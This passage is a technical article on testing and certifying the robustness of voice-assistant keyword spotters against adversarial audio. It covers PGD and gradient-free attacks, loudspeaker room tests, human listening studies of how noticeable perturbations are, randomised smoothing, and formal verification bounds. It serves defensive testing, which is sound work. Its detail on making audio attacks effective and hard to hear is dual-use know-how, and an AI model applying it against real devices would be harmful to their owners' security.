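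A device can run a slower check only on sounds that its always-on network flags as possible commands. Ahmed, Shumailov and colleagues describe this arrangement in *Towards More Robust Keyword Spotting for Voice Assistants*, where commercial assistants run the second check in the cloud. A voice-controlled lock could run both checks itself. At 30 possible commands a day and 2.5 seconds each, the second check would run for 75 seconds a day and use little battery power. But if an attack stops the always-on network from detecting the word "lock", the second check never runs, so that network has to resist blocking attacks on its own.

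### Confirming risky commands

Some protection needs no computation. For each word in the command list, the designer should ask how bad it would be for the device to obey it by mistake and how bad to miss it. In Jabbeen and colleagues' example of a smart door, the mildest attack makes the door ignore the word "open", and the worst makes it open when the owner has said something else.

Obeying "unlock" by mistake is dangerous, so the lock should open only when the classifier assigns the command a high probability, say 0.95, and the user provides the second proof the lock already requires. That proof shouldn't be a spoken "yes", which would go through the same microphone and classifier. If it is a button press or a confirmation on the owner's phone, an attacker has to defeat something besides the classifier.

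"Stop" needs the opposite treatment, because missing the word may hurt somebody, while a false stop wastes only a few seconds. The robot can act on a probability as low as 0.3 and should never wait for confirmation. An attacker who wants to block the word then has to push its probability below 0.3, which is harder than making another word score highest. The low threshold also causes more false stops, which the designer can count by leaving the robot in a room with a radio on.

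## Measuring robustness and proving it

A tester can measure robustness by attacking a classifier, or try to prove that no attack up to a given size will succeed. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more clips, while proofs give a lower bound. For keyword spotters, the two bounds are very far apart. Published proofs cover perturbations of about one or two steps on the 16-bit scale, much quieter than anything a loudspeaker attack would use. Makers therefore have to rely mostly on attacks, and must run them carefully enough to trust the results.

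### Seven tests, from clean speech to the finished device

1. Run unattacked sound through the device's complete software. For the smart lock, count missed "lock" commands, "lock" heard as "unlock", and false alarms in continuous sound separately.
2. Add ordinary random noise at every SNR that the attacks will use.
3. Run white-box PGD on the waveform, with gradients through the whole front end, several random starts and at least 100 steps.
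4. Try perturbations made for other networks, and an attack that needs only the device's answers.
5. Rebuild the attack around every defence in the device.
6. Play the most damaging perturbations through a loudspeaker in several rooms.
7. Repeat all of this on the compiled model, the program that runs on the chip.

The random noise used as a control must match the perturbation's RMS level, not just its peak. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019) compares a universal perturbation with uniform random noise of the same peak. With changes limited to 100 amplitude steps per sample, the perturbation succeeded 65% of the time, far more often than the noise. But uniform noise is 4.8 dB quieter than a perturbation that holds every sample at the same peak, so matching by peak can favour the attack. Playing the perturbation backwards gives a useful extra control,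 because it keeps the loudness and mix of frequencies but usually destroys the calculated pattern.

For PGD, the tester should fix the SNR and compute each clip's ε from it, as Olivier and Raj (2021) do in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. A curve from tests at 30, 20 and 10 dB is more informative than a single figure. If accuracy is lower with 200 steps than with 100, then 100 steps were not enough.

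Attacks without gradients take much longer. *Did you hear that?* (2018), which introduced Alzantot and colleagues' genetic attack, reports a median time of 37 seconds per clip on a desktop graphics card. At that rate, turning 500 clips into each of nine other words would take about 46 hours. A few hundred attempts are enough, because this test is mainly for catching a white-box attack that isn't working.

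Adaptive attacks need the most thought. Olivier and Raj's defence adds random noise to speech, then cleans it with a filter that passes no usable gradient. Their attack on it uses the straight-through estimator and averages 16 gradients. Because that estimator made neural codecs look more robust than they are, a tester should also attack through a smooth approximation of any step that blocks gradients, and keep whichever attack does more damage.

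In a room test, the tester should record the speech and the attack separately at the device's microphone and calculate the SNR from those recordings. The loudspeaker that plays the attack should also play equally loud random noise as a control. Bhattacharya and colleagues' room test at 15 dB did not include this control.

The compiled model usually offers no gradients, so the tester runs the saved perturbations on it, along with the attacks that need only answers.

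A clip should count as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose PGD fools the classifier on 20 of 100 clips and a transferred attack fools it on 15, including 10 of the same clips. The lower of the two accuracies is 80%, but an attacker who can try both attacks fools the classifier on 25 clips, so the robust accuracy is 75%.

### Signs of a faulty test

Several patterns in the results can reveal an attack that isn't working properly.

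| Pattern | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Accuracy stays high even when the perturbation is louder than the word | The attack has a bug or can't obtain useful gradients |
| FGSM fools more clips than PGD | Badly chosen PGD step size, or gradient masking |
| Transferred or gradient-free attacks do more damage than white-box ones | Gradient masking |
| Many perturbations are exactly zero | Rounding or clipping has removed the gradient |
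| Accuracy keeps falling as steps are added | The attack stopped too early |
| Random noise does as much damage as the attack | The attack adds loudness but no useful pattern |

The simplest check, in the first row, is that an attack with no limit on loudness should always succeed, because it can replace the word altogether. Olivier and Raj use the success rate of their unlimited attack only to confirm that the attack ran correctly. To compare defences, they measure the SNR at which it succeeded.

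Every attacked figure also needs the clean accuracy beside it, so that nobody mistakes ordinary errors for successful attacks.

### What people hear

A result such as "80% accuracy at 20 dB" is a poor guide to whether anyone would notice the attack, because SNR averages over the loud and quiet parts of a clip.

A one-second clip might have 0.4 seconds of speech at a level of 0.1 and 0.6 seconds of background at 0.001. A steady perturbation at a level of 0.005 gives an SNR of 22 dB over the whole clip, which meets the 20 dB guideline for unnoticeable noise. The SNR is 26 dB during the speech, but in the rest of the clip the perturbation is 14 dB louder than the background, and people will probably hear it.

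Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, attacked a small keyword spotter trained on Speech Commands. They made universal perturbations, each designed to work on any recording of one word. The best perturbation for each of the ten command words changed the network's answer on 50% to 84% of new recordings.

Earlier papers compared the largest sample of the perturbation with the largest sample of the clip, and treated anything below −32 dB as acceptable. In Vadillo and Santana's study, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, 89% to 99% of the perturbed clips in every class except silence passed by that measure. Vadillo and Santana then separated the word from the background, defining the word as the stretch that holds 95% of the clip's energy, and compared average levels instead of peaks. In the background, most clips failed the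 −32 dB limit, and in about half of them the perturbation was above −20 dB. One of the sound samples published with the study scores −32 dB by the usual measure and −7 dB by the proposed one.

Eighteen people then listened to clean and perturbed clips. Across all 216 clips, they misidentified 4 perturbed words and 9 clean ones, so the perturbations did not make the words harder to understand. But they gave a high score for naturalness to 66% of the clean clips and only 33% of the perturbed ones.

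In a second test, called ABX, each person heard the clean and perturbed versions of a clip, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. Someone guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Loudness of the original clip | Right answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% | 85–99% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78–98% |
| High | 55.6% | 38–72% |

Vadillo and Santana conclude that people could not distinguish the perturbed versions of loud clips, but 36 answers per row are too few to support that. A listener who hears the difference in 44% of trials and guesses in the rest would be right 72% of the time, which is within the interval. Measuring the rate to within five percentage points takes nearly 400 trials, or ten trials each for 40 people.

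In the journal version, Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022) used 36 listeners and again found the conventional measures unreliable. In the University of the Basque Country's *Seeking a way of preventing audio models for AI machine learning from being fooled* (2021), Vadillo says different kinds of sound will probably need different measures.

The design of a listening test also affects its result. In one experiment by Qin and colleagues, listeners reported noise in 19% of clean recordings. When the other recordings carried the louder perturbations made for rooms, listeners reported noise in only 6% of clean ones. Listeners may judge a clean clip partly by comparing it with the others, so every listening test needs its own clean clips.

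The task given to listeners also matters. Eisenhofer and colleagues asked people to rate several versions of a clip side by side, which Vadillo and Santana describe as suited to medium-quality sound and not to barely audible changes. In *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025), 200 volunteers compared pairs of perturbed versions and chose the one closer to the original. Existing similarity measures did not match these choices well enough, so the researchers needed a new model. Such comparisons can rank perturbations by how much they change the sound, but they can't establish whether anyone would notice the one that changes it least.

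For the lock, the attacker's looped sound is hardest to hide before the owner speaks, when nothing masks it. The most relevant test is to play the loop in a quiet hallway and ask people afterwards whether they noticed anything. ABX is stricter because it gives listeners a clean version for comparison, which a real owner doesn't have.

### Proof by majority vote

Even a careful series of attacks can miss one that works. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against every perturbation up to a certain size, including ones nobody has thought of. It turns an ordinary classifier into a voting one:

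1. Make many copies of the clip and add fresh random noise to every sample of each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma).
2. Classify every copy and take the majority answer.
3. From the votes, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of the probability that a noisy copy gets that answer.
4. If p is above one half, the certified radius is R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a normally distributed value falls with probability p. It is 0 for p = 0.5 and 1.96 for p = 0.975. The radius limits the total size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared samples.

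The formula comes from treating the noisy copies as a cloud around the clip. If the classifier labels 97.5% of the cloud "lock" and the 2.5% beyond a flat boundary "unlock", that boundary must be 1.96σ from the centre. A perturbation moves the whole cloud, and "lock" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the boundary has any other shape, the attacker has to move the cloud at least as far.

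Park, Chaudhari and colleagues applied this to a convolutional network on Speech Commands and ESC-50 in *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (2026). They scaled every clip to an average power of 1, used 10,000 noisy copies per clip and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Accuracy in the table is the share of clips with the right answer and a radius above zero. The SNR compares the clip with the largest perturbation its certificate covers, so a lower value means a stronger certificate.

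| σ | Median radius, both datasets | Speech Commands: accuracy | Speech Commands: median SNR | ESC-50: accuracy | ESC-50: median SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.0080 | 92.3% | 84 dB | 68.7% | 91 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.0160 | 92.6% | 78 dB | 68.5% | 85 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.0320 | 92.7% | 72 dB | 68.2% | 79 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.0640 | 92.1% | 66 dB | 65.5% | 73 dB |

The identical radii for two such different tasks have a simple explanation. When all 10,000 copies agree, the lower estimate of p is

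0.001^(1/10,000) = 0.99931,

and Φ⁻¹(0.99931) is about 3.2. At σ = 0.0025, no clip can have a radius above 3.2 × 0.0025 = 0.0080, which is exactly the median. The other medians also sit at their ceilings. They therefore depend on σ and the number of copies, and reveal nothing about how much further the network could have held out.

More copies would barely help. Ten times as many would raise the ceiling by 19%, and doubling it would take nearly 90 billion.

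The 7 dB difference between the datasets comes only from clip length. At an average power of 1, a one-second clip of 16,000 samples has a total size of √16,000, or 126.5. A five-second clip has a total size of 282.8, so the same radius is smaller relative to the longer clip.

### How small the certified perturbations are

The strongest median certificate on Speech Commands covers a perturbation 66 dB below the speech. In a 16-bit recording of fairly loud speech, that perturbation has a level of about 1.7 quantization steps. A perturbation at an SNR of 15 dB, as in Bhattacharya and colleagues' room test, has about 350 times the amplitude.

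Park and colleagues' noise was 34 dB below the speech, so louder noise would give larger certificates. But noise spread over 16,000 samples has a total size of about 126.5σ, while the certified radius can't exceed 3.2σ with 10,000 copies. The certified perturbation is therefore at least 32 dB quieter than the noise the network has to tolerate. A keyword spotter that works with noise 10 dB below the speech could at best be certified against perturbations 42 dB below the speech.

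Certifying the lock against its discreet attacker, at 20 dB, would require noise 12 dB louder than the speech. A small keyword spotter is unlikely to recognise words through that much noise, so this kind of certificate can't replace the attack tests.

### Which signal the certificate covers

Park and colleagues mainly argue that a radius means little unless the researcher also reports where the noise was added. They distinguish three cases. Adding noise to the waveform gives a certificate for added sound, while adding it to the log-mel spectrogram gives one for changes to the spectrogram. If the program adds noise to the waveform and then clips or rescales the result, the certificate still covers added sound, but it applies to the classifier together with the clipping or rescaling.

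On ESC-50 at σ = 0.02, smoothing the spectrogram gave 68.4% accuracy and smoothing the waveform gave 65.5%. On Speech Commands, smoothing the spectrogram gave slightly lower accuracy than smoothing the waveform. The higher accuracy on ESC-50 does not show that the spectrogram version resists added sound better. The largest possible certified radius at σ = 0.02 is 0.064, while a faint sound in a quiet band can raise one logarithm by 1.39, as in the earlier example. If the table holds plain natural logarithms, that one change is more than 20 times the largest radius.

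At σ = 0.0025, clipping the noisy samples to between −1 and 1 lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 80.1% on Speech Commands and from 68.7% to 53.7% on ESC-50. Park and colleagues report that clipping made the total change to a Speech Commands recording 272 times as large as the noise alone.

Most of that change comes from damage to the speech. A pure tone with an average power of 1 swings between −1.41 and 1.41, so clipping at ±1 flattens it half the time. The speech clip has a size of 126.5, and the noise has a size of 0.0025 × 126.5 = 0.316. The distortion is 272 times the size of the noise, or 86, which is about 3 dB below the speech. An ordinary recording on the −1 to 1 scale already lies within the limits, so clipping would hardly alter it.

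Park and colleagues also report a factor of 351 for rescaling each noisy clip by its peak. Their printed formula restores the original peak, which would change almost nothing. The figure is consistent with rescaling to a peak of 1, which would reduce the speech to about an eighth of its amplitude. These large factors come from the choice of scale, but they still support reporting every step applied after the noise. A maker should also report the SNR and the share of clips certified at that SNR, since a median at the sampling ceiling hides the differences between clips.

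### What 10,000 passes cost

SpotOn's compact transformer takes 115 milliseconds per pass on a Raspberry Pi 4, so certifying one second of sound with 10,000 passes would take 1,150 seconds, or about 19 minutes. The NXP chip runs its network in 3.8 milliseconds, but because the noise is added to the waveform, it must also recompute the MFCCs for each noisy copy. That takes another 42 milliseconds, so 10,000 passes would take nearly 8 minutes.

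A maker can do this work on a server before release, but the proof applies to the majority vote, not to a single pass of the network, so the device also has to take a vote. If it uses fewer copies, its answer may occasionally differ from the certified classifier's. A unanimous vote over 100 copies is enough to prove a radius of 1.5σ, almost half the ceiling for 10,000, but running them would take 4.6 seconds on the NXP chip.

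### Voting on transcripts and speakers

Voting is difficult in speech transcription. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of a sentence typically produced 100 different transcripts, so no transcript had a majority. They instead used ROVER, an older program that votes word by word, on 16 copies of each recording. They also trained the recogniser on noisy speech.

As a practical defence, this worked fairly well against attacks that took it into account. A targeted attack on the undefended recogniser succeeded at an SNR of 27 dB. With σ = 0.02, the attack needed a much louder perturbation, at an SNR of 8 dB, but the word error rate without an attack rose from 8% to 14%. MP3 compression alone lowered the SNR at which the attack succeeded only to 16 dB.

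Olivier and Raj also proved a certificate for transcripts. If more than half of the noisy copies of a recording produce transcripts within a chosen word error rate of some sentence, more than half will still do so after any perturbation smaller than R. They did not compute any of these certificates because each would need thousands of passes through a large model.

A small keyword spotter could use the defence without the proof. Sixteen passes, each with newly computed MFCCs, would take 0.73 seconds on the NXP chip with its accelerator, which is fast enough for one decision a second. A simple majority vote would be enough, since there are only about a dozen possible answers. The maker would still have to train the network on noise and run the adaptive test.

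*Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for certifying systems that identify who is speaking. Such a system turns a recording into a list of numbers and picks the enrolled speaker whose average list is closest. The method averages the lists from up to 100,000 noisy copies of the recording and derives a radius from how much closer that average is to the nearest speaker than to the second nearest. It needs no retraining when someone enrols, so it might also suit devices whose owners record their own wake word.

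The radii were again tiny, with plots at the default noise level (σ = 0.01) covering only a few thousandths. For a three-second clip on the usual −1 to 1 scale, a radius of 0.004 corresponds to a level of about 0.6 of a 16-bit step. The systems withstood much larger perturbations in PGD tests, but Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might bring the measured accuracy closer to the certified accuracy. Computation took about 30 seconds with one model and 120 seconds with the other.

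Korzh and colleagues calculate the chance that a certificate is wrong as 1 − (1 − α)^(K + 1), where K is the number of enrolled speakers and α is the failure level of each statistical estimate. With the default values, α = 0.001 and K = 1,118, this comes to 67%. The real rate is probably far lower because the estimates are conservative, but a guarantee that allows for so much error is of little use. Setting α to one in a million would reduce the figure to about 0.1%, and they found that the choice of α had little effect on the results.

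A certificate also applies to only one recording. The lock's owner says "lock" slightly differently each time, and Korzh and colleagues point out that another recording of the same person may have a smaller radius. The certificate doesn't cover a cloned voice either. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (2026) notes that existing methods generally can't certify against synthetic speech, and favours estimating the probability that an input is adversarial.

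### Calculating bounds through the front end

In formal verification, a program calculates the range of values that each part of the network can take across all allowed perturbations, and checks that the right class always has the highest score. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020) did this for speaker-recognition networks of about 220 neurons. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) extended the calculation back through the log-mel front end to the waveform.

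Windowing, the Fourier transform and the mel filters only multiply and add, so the program can follow them exactly. The difficult steps are squaring, which gives the power, and the logarithm. If a Fourier value x lies between 2 and 4, its square lies between 4 and 16. Using only that range discards the link between x and its square, and the lost precision builds up at every later step. Ryou and colleagues keep the link by placing the square between two straight lines:

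6x − 9 ≤ x² ≤ 6x − 8.

For any x in the range, the square is now known to within 1 instead of 12. They treat the logarithm similarly, and keep the lower bound on the power above zero because the logarithm is undefined at zero. On recordings of spoken digits, replacing the lines with plain ranges cut the share of certified clips from 86% to 61% at −90 dB, and from 70% to 20% at −80 dB. The decibel levels are for the perturbation's peak relative to the clip's peak.

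The Speech Commands network was small, with two recurrent layers of 50 units that processed the spectrogram one window at a time. It used only ten mel bands and audio downsampled to 8,000 samples a second. With 35 possible words, it classified 80% of clips correctly. Of the correctly classified clips tested, the program certified 75% at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB.

A change of −100 dB is a third of one step on the 16-bit scale, even for a clip that peaks at full scale. A 16-bit recording can't store a change that small, so the certificate doesn't rule out any attack that could be saved as a 16-bit file. The calculated ranges may also be wider than the real ones, so a clip the program fails to certify may still be safe.
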